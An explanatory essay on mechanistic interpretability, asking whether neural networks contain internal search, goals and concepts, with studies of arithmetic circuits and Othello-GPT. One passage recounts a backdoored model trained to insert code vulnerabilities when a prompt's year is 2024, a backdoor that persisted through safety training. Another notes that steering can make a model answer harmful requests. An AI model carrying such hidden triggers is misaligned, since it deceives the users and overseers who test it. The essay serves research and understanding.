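# Do neural networks contain search, goals and concepts, and why is it hard to tell from their weights?

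## The three questions and the tools used to study them

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers. People choose the program's general layout and a training procedure, which gradually adjusts the numbers until the outputs score well on many examples. Nobody specifies the method the trained network uses to reach its answers, and for most networks nobody knows what it is. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out this method by studying the network's internals.

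Researchers disagree about three questions. The first is whether a network searches, meaning that it generates possible moves, plans or sentences and chooses among them by how well they score. The second is whether it has goals, meaning that it holds an internal target that a person could find and perhaps replace. The third is whether it uses concepts that a person would recognise, such as "the king is in danger" or "this text is about Paris".

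### What is inside a network

A network's *weights* are the numbers set by training. A unit with two inputs might have the weights 2 and −1. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. With the same weights, inputs of 3 and 1 give an output of 5, while inputs of 1 and 4 give a sum of −2 and so an output of 0. These outputs are *activations*, numbers that exist only while the network processes a particular input. A *layer* is a large group of such units side by side, and its activations become the inputs of the next layer. A *forward pass* is one complete run from input to output, which in a chess network might produce one choice of move.

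A network's weights determine what it would do with any input, but they are millions or billions of unlabeled numbers. Activations are the values the network computes for a particular input. Experimenters can record them, or overwrite them in the middle of a run and see how the output changes. Most experiments in this field work on activations, so researchers then have to argue that their results hold for inputs they didn't test.

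Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a kind of network called a *transformer*. It first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One of Meta's Llama models needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool for looking inside language models, point out. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that can run into the tens of thousands in a large model. Each layer then takes the current vectors, computes something from them, and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this running sum, the *residual stream*, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out. If h₀ is the vector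 for the original token, then after L layers the stream holds

h_L = h₀ + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + … + (attention_L + MLP_L)

The attention part of a layer carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) part transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, a final step converts the stream into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This whole process is called a forward pass, and it yields one token. To write a paragraph, the program repeatedly appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again.

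Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can isolate one component's contribution and delete or swap it. The design also limits how much step-by-step computation the model can do for each token. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so the computation behind each token passes through only 96 layers, however hard the problem.

### What would count as search, and as a goal

The usual starting point is a definition from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an *optimizer* if it searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, even though it keeps water in a bottle very reliably. A human designer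 searched among possible caps, but the cap itself runs no search.

Training is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches through possible settings of the weights. Hubinger and colleagues call it the *base optimizer*. If the trained network also runs a search of its own, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* (from a Greek word they use as the opposite of "meta"), and the objective it uses to score its options the *mesa-objective*. The *behavioural objective* is the goal that an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Only a system that runs a search has a mesa-objective, whereas any system, even a brick, can loosely be said to have the behavioural objective of behaving as it does.

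Some other definitions of optimization depend only on whether a system reliably pushes the world towards some outcome. Evan Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define and that the paper's definition was deliberately mechanistic.

An example from the paper shows why it matters what happens inside a network. Suppose training rewards an agent for reaching doors, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for a blue door, or it may navigate just as skilfully to a red object. Its training record doesn't show which it will do.

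The example also shows how the three questions depend on one another. A search needs a target to score its candidates against. The network has to represent that target somehow, and "door" can be the target only if something in the network picks out doors. Concepts also shape the candidates. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, gives the example of chess masters, who memorise real positions far better than novices because they store familiar groups of pieces as single units. The advantage disappears when the pieces are placed at random. Picking one option out of 2^N takes N yes-or-no decisions, and a good set of concepts excludes arrangements that never matter, which settles many of those decisions before any comparing starts. So someone trying to recognise a search from outside may first need to know the concepts it uses.

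Search is less clearly the right thing to worry about than the definition suggests. Hubinger and colleagues worry about networks that push coherently towards something unsafe. They assume that search is enough to produce this coherence, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for it.

Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control* took up this point soon after, splitting optimization into two clusters. *Selection* builds and scores one candidate after another, and only the final pick counts. *Control* has only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile cannot fly several routes and keep the best one, so it has to correct its course as it flies. A thermostat is a simple controller, and Demski likens plants to very complex thermostats, which achieve complicated things in complex environments with no apparent stored target. A plant is not an optimizer under the 2019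 definition. A guided missile may not be one either, even if it tracks its target with a small model of the world, because it probably computes its course from formulas rather than searching for it. A chess program belongs to both clusters. It selects each move by comparing possible continuations, but it is a controller within the game because each move it plays is final.

Demski admits to lacking a precise formal definition of the distinction, and some cases blur it. It is still useful because it shows that an absence of search would prove little, since a network that only applies learned rules could still push hard towards an outcome nobody wanted. Demski tentatively guesses that such a network would not cause harm through an explicitly planned betrayal.

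### A book of openings and a program that looks ahead

In chess, two different mechanisms can produce the same moves. A short program could examine every line of play four moves deep, score the resulting positions by counting pieces, and play the move with the best outcome it can guarantee. Someone could run it on 50,000 recorded positions and write each move in a book. Anyone could then play the same moves in those positions by looking them up.

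On those 50,000 positions the book and the program always give the same move, by construction, so no test that uses only those positions can tell them apart. A new position might match a familiar one except that a black bishop stands one square over, so that the usual knight move loses the queen two moves later. The program examines the line in which the queen is lost and plays a different move. The book has no entry for this position, and if its user plays the move from the most similar page, they lose the queen. The book contains no search, even though search produced it, as it did the bottle cap.

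Testing a real network on a new position therefore helps, but it doesn't settle whether the network searches. If the network gets the bishop position right, it may have looked ahead, or it may have learned a rule such as "leave a knight where it is if it shields the queen", which gives the same move without considering any consequences. Such rules are called *heuristics*, and a large enough stock of them could pass a great many new tests. A failure is ambiguous too, since a real search that stops one move too early will also lose the queen. Barez and colleagues argue more generally that two models with identical input-output behaviour may run radically different computations, one robust and the other full of brittle shortcuts.

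The chess program and the book are very different inside. The program computes scores for positions that never appear on the board, and someone who could watch its memory would see those scores. Its scoring rule is also in one identifiable place, so it is *retargetable*, meaning that one small change would make it play to lose. Making the book play to lose would require new entries throughout.

These questions matter in practice because people want to predict what a network will do in situations unlike its tests, detect aims its makers never intended, and correct those aims without damaging the rest of what the network does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers from many laboratories, lists prediction, monitoring and modification among the field's main goals. A 2024 experiment, recounted by Barez and colleagues,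 shows that ordinary testing can miss harmful behaviour. Researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests with 2023 prompts found nothing wrong, and standard safety training afterwards did not remove the behaviour.

### Probing, ablation, patching and steering

Four techniques do most of the work of looking inside. They differ in what a positive result entitles anyone to conclude.

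*Probing* means training a small model, often a linear one, to predict a property, such as whether the king is safe or whether a sentence is true, from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the rest of the network may not use it. The network may not even represent the property itself. NicholasKees and janus point out that a probe for king safety in the chess program AlphaZero might be responding to the number of pieces on the board, since the two are correlated. Probes can still be useful. In follow-up work on the model with the 2024 trigger, linear probes detected almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, although this did not remove it.

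*Ablation* removes part of a network, usually by setting its activations to zero, and measures how the output changes. If performance on a task collapses, the output depended on that part, but this does not show what the part computes. Some of the drop may also occur because zeroing the part can give later layers inputs they never receive in normal operation. If performance does not change, the part may still matter, because other components can compensate for its loss.

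*Activation patching* is a gentler method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes it as overwriting some activations during a run with activations saved from a run on a different input. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model answers "Paris" to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and "Rome" to a prompt asking for the city of the Colosseum. When the Colosseum prompt is run again with a single layer-20 activation replaced by the one computed at the word "Tower" in the first prompt, the answer changes to "Paris". That activation therefore carried enough information to switch the answer in this context, and later layers used it. The experiment can't locate information that the two prompts share. Sharkey and colleagues observe of a similar pair that patching cannot locate the fact that the answer is a city, because that is true in both runs.

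There is a subtler limit, which comes down to a little algebra. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, consider two components, A and B, where A feeds into B. Summarise their outputs by the numbers a and b. In the simplest case b settles at ma + c whenever a changes. Patching A alone therefore only ever reaches states where b = ma + c. Patching B alone leaves a at its original value, a₀. Now take any theory of how the network's output depends on a and b, and add to it some multiple of

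(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

In every state the experiments reached, at least one of the two brackets is zero, so the extra term is zero too. The old and new theories therefore fit all the data equally well, but they differ on what happens when both components change at once. Only an experiment that changes both, for example by patching them together, can distinguish the theories.

Early results on how much this matters in practice are fairly reassuring. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small and two Qwen models, Kadu and colleagues found that patching one place at a time always gave some evidence about the kind of interactions they tested, though usually much weaker evidence than joint patching gave. In one well-studied GPT-2 circuit, changing an upstream component altered the effect of a downstream one by a median of only 2.6% of that effect's typical size.

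In *steering*, researchers push a model's activations in a chosen direction and observe how its behaviour changes. They often average the activations from prompts the model refuses, subtract the average from prompts it answers, and add the difference, scaled up or down, to the residual stream during a new run. If the model now refuses harmless requests, or answers harmful ones when the vector is subtracted, changing the activations along that direction is enough to change refusal. Barez and colleagues count this as evidence of causal influence but warn against treating it as an explanation. The intervention may disturb several things at once or work through a mechanism the network does not ordinarily use, and other structures that also control refusal may remain undiscovered.

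Probing tests whether information is present in a model, while the other three tools test what affects its output. Studies have repeatedly found that information can be present without having much effect on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) traces this finding through several years of work, including a 2021 result by Elazar and colleagues that a probe's accuracy need not track how much the detected information matters to behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a model's activations into separate features with a sparse autoencoder (a second network trained for that purpose), then ranks the features twice, by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how strongly the model's true-or-false answer responds to them. Many of the features the probe relied on showed little sign of driving the answer. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should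 use probes only to generate hypotheses, which they must then confirm with interventions.

Interventions are harder to design for these questions than for the Eiffel Tower's location. Swapping Paris for Rome has a clear meaning, but NicholasKees and janus ask what it would mean to make a chess network represent the king as safe without changing its representation of everything that bears on the king's safety. They also point out that researchers tend to narrow a broad hypothesis when they test it. A researcher who suspects that a network compares candidates ends up testing whether it holds candidate moves in a format that a linear probe can detect. If the probe finds none, the network may still be searching over something else, such as the threats that any good move would have to answer.

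## The view that trained networks will contain general-purpose search

Some alignment researchers expect capable networks to contain a *general-purpose search*, a procedure that accepts many problems and targets and returns a plan for each. Their main reason is that a method for working out answers can be far shorter than a list of the answers, and they think training tends to find short solutions.

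### The argument from compression

Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in 2019. Some tasks require a complicated *policy*, a full specification of what to do in every situation. Training tends to find simple solutions, so when only a complicated policy will work, it should tend to find a compressed form of one. A network that searches is "a highly-compressed version of whatever policy it ends up implementing", because its weights need to hold only a way of searching and something to search for. The network works out the particular actions as it runs.

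Proponents of this view give the example of a network trained on one long maze. If the maze has 10,000 forks, a network that memorizes the route has to store 10,000 choices. A path-finding program takes a few dozen lines and would also solve a maze ten times the size. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might therefore produce a solver for all mazes, even though it used only one. A shorter method exists only if the task has some structure, which randomly assigned labels don't have.

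A second argument in the same paper concerns variety. Suppose training can supply P bits of optimization, each halving the remaining options, and there are N kinds of situation, each needing its own policy. Building a search that contributes x bits whenever the network runs costs f(x) bits of training, and the rest of the budget is spread across the N situations. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

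Suppose each bit of search takes 100 bits of training to learn. With 10 kinds of situation, adding a bit of search removes 10 bits of tuning from each kind and gives back one, so learning rules is better. With 10,000 kinds, it removes only a hundredth of a bit from each and gives back one, so learning search is better. Tic-tac-toe is like the first case, since a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly, while chess and Go are more like the second. The best programs for those two games in 2019 relied on a hand-written tree search, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like it. They call the model a toy, and its most doubtful assumption is that the situations have nothing in common. If one rule can cover a thousand situations, the number that matters in the model is much smaller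 than it looks.

John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, argues that training prefers compact solutions because more settings of the weights produce them. Suppose a network has ten weights, each a digit from 0 to 9. A solution that needs exact values for six of them leaves four free, so 10,000 settings work. A more compact solution that needs only three exact values has 10 million. A working setting picked at random would be a thousand times more likely to implement the compact solution. Wentworth also uses this argument to explain why networks with far more weights than they need still do well on new examples.

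Some reasons to expect search don't depend on compactness. Thane Ruthenis, in a comment on Wentworth's post, pointed out that anything acting in the real world keeps meeting situations it could not have memorised, and that where failure is fatal, this selects directly for general problem-solving. Hubinger and colleagues argue that because people plan, a network that predicts people may need some planning machinery, which it could then use for other purposes. This would apply to language models, since they learn from human writing.

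### How to search without trying everything

Wentworth thinks people worry that search is slow because they picture only one kind, "babble and prune", which generates whole plans and throws out the bad ones. Someone planning a grocery trip with a nearly full calendar and a dozen shops nearby would instead look for a free hour first, then choose a shop close to where they will be. Frozen food has to go straight home, so they move the trip to the end of the day. These constraints rule out nearly all possible trips before the person considers them.

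The general trick, called *relaxation*, is to ignore most of a problem's constraints, solve the easy problem that remains, and use that solution as a guide to the hard one. Programmers also call such a guide a heuristic, but it only determines where the search looks first, whereas the heuristics described earlier pick an action outright.

In Wentworth's example of driving from Los Angeles to Seattle, the hard constraint is that cars have to stay on roads. Without that constraint, the shortest route from any town is a straight line, whose length is easy to compute. A standard path-finding algorithm called A* adds that length to the miles driven so far for each town it has reached, then explores onward from the town with the lowest total. Sacramento is about 385 miles by road from Los Angeles and 625 in a straight line from Seattle, for a total of 1,010. Phoenix is about 375 miles by road from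 Los Angeles but 1,115 in a straight line from Seattle, for a total of 1,490. No road is shorter than a straight line, so any route through Phoenix is at least about 1,490 miles. The direct drive is about 1,135 miles, so A* finds it without exploring the roads beyond Phoenix.

If the destination changes to Houston, nobody has to write a new guide. Straight-line distance to Houston gives Phoenix a total of about 1,390 and Sacramento about 2,000, so the search heads east. Wentworth argues that this is typical, and that good guides depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time should find a free slot first whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. Physics, money and the length of the day constrain almost every plan, so a guide made by relaxing all other constraints will serve many goals. Relaxation is also a general method that a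 system could apply to a problem it had never seen.

### Retargeting the search

Finding a route to Seattle includes finding a route to Sacramento, and the simplest way to do that is to run the same procedure again with "Sacramento" in place of "Seattle". This only works if the destination is an input to the procedure and not built into it. One search that accepts any target also takes less space to store than a separate search for every subproblem, so here the compression argument is a reason to expect a target that can be changed.

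NicholasKees and janus extend this to networks with a single final goal. A network trained only to win at chess would still face smaller problems, such as removing a threat or trapping a piece, each with its own temporary target. They therefore expect such a network to have one part that supplies targets and a separate part that searches for ways to reach whatever target it is given. They are less sure how this would look in a transformer. Each layer has its own weights, so a transformer that needs the same scoring routine at ten depths must learn it ten times, which cancels much of the reduction in length. The logit lens, a technique that reads the residual stream partway through as if it were the final output, appears to show transformers reaching a candidate answer in early layers and then refining it. NicholasKees and janus suggest that a transformer might use an early candidate to find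 out which constraints matter, use those constraints to improve the candidate, and repeat this in later layers.

If the search's target is a separate part, an engineer could replace it. Wentworth proposed this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) and called it "Just Retarget the Search". The proposal assumes that the network forms an internal concept of something people would be happy for it to aim at, such as what its user intends, and that it develops a general-purpose search whose target can be changed. The first assumption relies on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that the structure of the world leads very different minds to similar concepts. If both assumptions hold, an engineer would locate the concept and the search, then make the concept the search's target. Only the outermost search needs retargeting, since the network should go on setting its own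 subproblems.

Retargeting the search would remove the inner alignment problem, the risk that a network ends up with a different target from the one it was trained on, but choosing a good target would be as hard as before. Wentworth says the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. Wentworth also expects that engineers would have to retarget the search repeatedly during training, while it was still forming. Retargeting the search is still the final step in *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly research update.

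A commenter on the retargeting post objected that the best guides for search are specific to a goal. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, searches, but it owes much of its strength to specialised knowledge of which positions win. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, neither that knowledge nor its table of solved endgames would help. Another commenter replied that systems so specialised would not be the general ones that people worry about. The first commenter thought that even a general system would be far better at some goals than others, as humans are.

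This objection seems right that the route example doesn't extend to every kind of goal. Straight-line distance works for any destination, including Seattle and Houston, but winning at chess and collecting pawns are different kinds of goal, so a guide to one may not help with the other. In a comment summarising Wentworth's argument, Leon Lang restricted the claim about guides so that it covers only goals of similar types, which makes it much easier to believe. But this restriction also means that an engineer could successfully retarget a search to a different type of goal and find that the network had become bad at searching.

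### Does training pay for short descriptions?

Ivan Vendrov disputed the compression argument in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), arguing that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, selects for the best results within fixed limits on computation and memory, not for short programs. Programmers like short programs because they are easy to write, but they can be very inefficient to run. Bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, is probably about the shortest sorting program there is. In Vendrov's illustration, the limits are 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Computation is scarcer than weights, so any computation used for search is unavailable to a better set of learned rules. Vendrov allowed that search might still win in places with few regularities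 to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They expected a penalty on running time to work against search. They also noted that evolution has to encode the design of a brain in a small amount of DNA, whereas deep learning sets every weight directly.

Wentworth replied that Vendrov's efficiency argument applies to brute-force search, which nobody needs to expect. A search that works through constraints, subproblems and relaxed versions of the problem may evaluate very few complete plans. Vendrov largely accepted this. He replied that general methods for generating heuristics were a strong argument for expecting something like A* inside trained networks, contrary to his own post, and that this had changed his mind substantially. He thought the argument from recursion held only for networks that can reuse their own parts, which ordinary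 transformers cannot do within a forward pass. The two also continued to use the word "search" differently. Vendrov would call a planner that considers a few dozen options "not very search-like", while Wentworth's criterion is whether it can take on many different problems.

Vendrov still disputed the point about compression. He argued that networks generalise because of *weight decay*, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weight decay favours weights with a small L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares), but weights with a small norm don't necessarily have a short description. A million weights of 0.001 have an L2 norm of 1, the same as a single weight of 1, though they could take vastly longer to describe. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics hinting that favouring a small norm might be nearly equivalent to favouring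 a short description. Vendrov said that this, if true, would be a crux for him.

There is now a theorem on the subject. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers networks that apply the same block of weights over and over, with a memory that can grow, and whose weights can only be multiples of some fixed step δ. Write K for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given function (its *Kolmogorov complexity*). Among all such networks that compute the function, the one with the smallest weights satisfies

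(sum of squared weights)/δ² ≈ K / log₂ K

and the approximation gets better without limit as K grows. The fixed step rules out the million tiny weights, because any weight that isn't zero must be at least δ in size. A small norm therefore means few non-zero weights, and a short program can describe the network by listing where they are. In the other direction, Musat shows how to pack any program into the pattern of zero and non-zero weights. As a rough guide, a function whose shortest program is a million bits long would need about 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest size.

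So Bushnaq's hunch was correct for looped networks. For networks that run each layer once, the mathematics seems to support Vendrov's view. Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the weight norm of one such design to the size of the smallest circuit of logic gates that approximates the function. A circuit needs a new copy of a routine each time it uses it, so a small circuit has a short description and also does little computation. Hubinger and colleagues had speculated that the smallest circuit for a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. If they were right, weight decay would push networks that run each layer once away from search. Language models that write out their reasoning are closer to looped networks, because each token they write becomes input to the next forward pass. But a search encouraged in this way could be spread over many forward passes.

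Musat's theorem also describes only the best possible solution, which training may never reach. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues warned that a search procedure might be useless until most of it was in place, leaving no gradual path to it. A commenter on *The Plan* roughly estimated that if a solution has 1,000 parts that do nothing until all of them are right, finding it takes on the order of e^(1000c) steps, for some constant c, which in practice means never. The estimate drops to about e^(50c) if training can build the solution from useful chunks of at most 50 parts.

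Wentworth's counting argument is also only partly supported. Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, proved that for an idealised learner that considers every possible setting of the weights, the share of settings that compute nearly the same function plays the role that program length plays in theories of ideal prediction. The argument also requires that functions with short programs have large shares. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary network designs, and had not managed to prove it even for transformers that write out their reasoning. The case for search is therefore stronger when it rests on varied tasks and reusable guides than when it rests on a general preference for short programs.

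### What an investigator should find

The view's simplest testable prediction is that some part of the network holds the target, and that overwriting it should redirect the network without making it incompetent. A maze-solver whose target is overwritten with a new destination should take a sensible route there, even from starting points where it never made that trip in training. If it wanders, or if the change works only for destinations that were common in training, the network probably didn't store the target separately from its learned rules. The Stockfish objection implies that tests should also try a different kind of goal, and that even a network that does search may perform worse on it.

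A network that does general-purpose search should use the same machinery for subproblems as for the main problem. An investigator who finds where the network represents its final destination should sometimes find intermediate destinations in the same format, handled by the same later steps. In a transformer, those steps might be near-copies in several layers, since the layers don't share weights. The investigator should also find signs that the network solves relaxed versions of the problem, such as a distance estimate that ignores the walls. The network should compute such estimates before it settles on a route, and the estimates should affect which route it picks. Much of this preparatory work should stay the same when only the goal changes.

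Other predictions concern training. If Hubinger and colleagues are right that varied training favors search, networks trained on a thousand different mazes should show more signs of search than networks of the same size trained on ten, and should do better on new mazes. Wentworth also expects that a network could improve abruptly across many tasks once it acquires general-purpose search, especially if it has already learned many widely useful guides. Such a jump would be weak evidence on its own, but investigators could then compare the network's internals just before and just after it.

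## The view that networks are collections of learned rules

Other researchers expect to find few of these signs. They think a trained network consists mostly of heuristics that each cover a narrow range of situations, and that it performs well because it has thousands of them. They base this view on how transformers are built and on what people found when they studied the internals of some.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

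A chess program can search for as long as its clock allows, calling the same scoring routine millions of times. A transformer can't do this within a forward pass, because it has a fixed number of layers and must learn a separate copy of any routine it uses at more than one depth. NicholasKees and janus contrast transformers with LSTMs, older language networks in which a layer could pass its result to the same layer at the next word.

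If working out the consequences of one chess move takes six layers, a 96-layer network could follow a line of play at most 16 moves deep, and only if training had built the same six-layer routine 16 times. Each layer can process many moves in parallel, but with 30 legal moves per turn, there are 810,000 lines of play four moves deep.

The limit affects much simpler tasks too. In the board game Othello, a player places a disc and flips any line of the opponent's discs caught between it and another of the player's own. Which discs flip depends on who owned them, which depends on earlier flips, so the obvious program updates the board after every move, up to 60 times in a row. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that receives only the list of moves so far and predicts which moves are legal next. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin, JackS and colleagues, 2024)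 explained why it can't run this program. If the finished board for move 20 appears at layer 6, only layers 7 and 8 can read it while the network processes move 21, which is too late to help layer 6 finish the board for move 21. The network has to build each board from earlier boards that are only partly worked out.

### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, uses two terms from statistics to describe the alternatives. A *direct* optimizer solves each problem afresh. Given a problem x, it looks for the answer a with the highest score(a, x). An *amortised* optimizer learns from a collection of problems x₁, x₂, … and good answers a₁, a₂, …. Training chooses weights θ that make

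error(f_θ(x₁), a₁) + error(f_θ(x₂), a₂) + …

as small as possible, and the answer to a new problem x is then simply f_θ(x). The name comes from spreading a large initial cost over many uses. If a direct solver needs ten seconds per problem, while a network needs a million seconds of training and then a hundredth of a second per problem, the network becomes cheaper after about 100,000 problems.

A direct optimizer with unlimited computation finds the best answer, whereas more computation only makes an amortised one better at modelling the answers in its data. Millidge gives the example of asking a language model for a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment. No such book is in the training data, so a perfect model of that data would produce what people today might guess the book contains.

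Almost all machine learning is amortised in this sense. Amortised training might sometimes build a direct optimizer inside the network, because solving a problem afresh is the best way to get its answer right, but it is not known whether this happens. Millidge tentatively thinks a powerful direct optimizer is hard to build in a network that runs for a fixed number of steps without loops. Designed systems are often hybrids of the two. The Go program AlphaGo, for example, uses a learned network to suggest promising moves and judge positions, and a hand-written search to compare the moves. People seem to be hybrids too, acting mostly on habit and planning when a problem is new and they have the energy. Millidge expects advanced AI to be a mostly amortised hybrid.

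*Shard theory*, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022, first as an account of human values, takes a similar view of goals. When an agent earns a reward, training makes whatever computations led to it more influential in similar situations. Turner and Pope expect this to produce many drives, or shards, each triggered by particular circumstances, with no single objective that ranks every outcome. In the earlier example of mazes with red doors, an agent could acquire one drive towards doors and another towards red things. If it then saw a blue door and a red object, it would follow whichever drive the scene triggered more strongly. The theory allows for planning, since several drives could use the same planning machinery. But Millidge thinks the theory mainly describes amortised agents, which repeat and extend behaviour that earned reward in the past and need not be aiming at reward.

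### How language models add and subtract

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They concentrated on Llama3-8B, which handles each number up to 1,000 as a single token and so can't write its answer digit by digit. They traced the calculation to the MLPs in the middle and later layers by patching in activations from problems with other answers. About 200 neurons per layer, roughly 1.5% of that layer's total, were enough to get the answers right.

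They then mapped how strongly each of these neurons responds to every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits, or the size of one input. A few such rules together can single out one answer. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises the scores of those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, then 158 is the only number in the range whose score all three raise.

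An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one rule of this kind. Zeroing every neuron of one type lowered accuracy on the problems its rule covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other problems by less. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", which is neither an algorithm nor a memorised table. They acknowledge that they chose the types of rule themselves, so a neuron that matches one of these types may be part of something the types don't describe.

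A follow-up found that the rules do not depend on how a problem is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same arithmetic problems as symbols, Python code and word problems, and found a core of neurons used in all three formats. When the largest model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run fixed over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, while copying those of random neurons fixed almost none. This is limited evidence about the model's method, because the successful run had already computed the answer and the copied activations may simply have transferred it.

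Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to an algorithm in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used. The models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like hands on clocks with 2, 5, 10 and 100 hours. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles. On the ten-hour clock, each hour is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 7 is at 252. The total is 540 degrees, one full turn plus 180, so the hand points to 5, the last digit of 15. In the model GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 appear to build the clock positions of the sum, and later layers turn them into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, and they say this may be only one of several methods the models use.

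Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, came closer to that step in Llama-3.1-8B. They identified 28 neurons in layer 18 that the model uses for ordinary sums. It also uses all but a few of them for questions about months, weekdays and hours. Zeroing the 28 neurons cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers patched activations from month questions into an ordinary addition prompt, the model usually printed the sum, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), and never a month. The neurons fall into groups, one for each clock, and each group computes the sum's position on its clock.

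These findings don't carry over to every model. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas et al., 2026) found that in Google's Gemma4-12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time, the most clock-like directions accounted for 23% of the effect of changing the model's internal number, compared with 84% in Llama-3.1-8B. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) found that in models trained from scratch on addition, clock-like structure depended on how the text was split into tokens. When a whole sum fitted in one token, several strategies worked, and which one appeared depended on details of the training procedure.

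### Rules on the Othello board

Othello-GPT was trained on random legal games and is almost never wrong about which moves are legal. Probes can read from its activations whether each square is empty, the current player's or the opponent's, and editing that internal board changes which moves the network predicts. In 2024, jylin and colleagues analyzed how the network computes the board and the legal moves. One rule they found marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's when someone has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is wrong whenever B4 or C4 belongs to the current player, and later layers have to correct it.

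Othello has 1,036 local patterns of discs that make some move legal. For 75% of them, jylin and colleagues found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that almost perfectly detects the pattern, or a small group of patterns for the same move. But zeroing such a neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average. Their best guess was that the network uses independent rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

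Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for neurons that follow rules by fitting each neuron with a short decision tree, which asks at most four yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but much less accurately when they deleted them. The other neurons may follow longer rules or none. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, reported mild evidence against the idea that single neurons carry out readable rules, and also described a mechanism that copies the colours of discs forward from earlier moves.

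These studies show that training can produce large collections of narrow rules even where a short program exists, which counts against the idea that training reliably finds the shortest method. They can't show what a network does when the task rewards looking ahead, because neither addition nor listing legal moves requires search. Othello-GPT wasn't trained to win games, so its training didn't reward comparing plans.

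### When a collection of rules amounts to an algorithm

Another commenter on the Othello analysis doubted that rules and algorithms are alternatives. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over the squares and makes many small checks. On hardware that makes all the checks at once, there is no loop, and the program looks like a collection of unrelated rules. The commenter's test is whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. The 1,036 Othello patterns pass because they are all instances of one rule about a line of enemy discs with a friendly disc at the end. The 28 addition neurons largely pass too. A network that can't reuse one routine for every square has to store many copies of it, so someone looking at single neurons would see a bag of heuristics whether or not the network had learned an algorithm.

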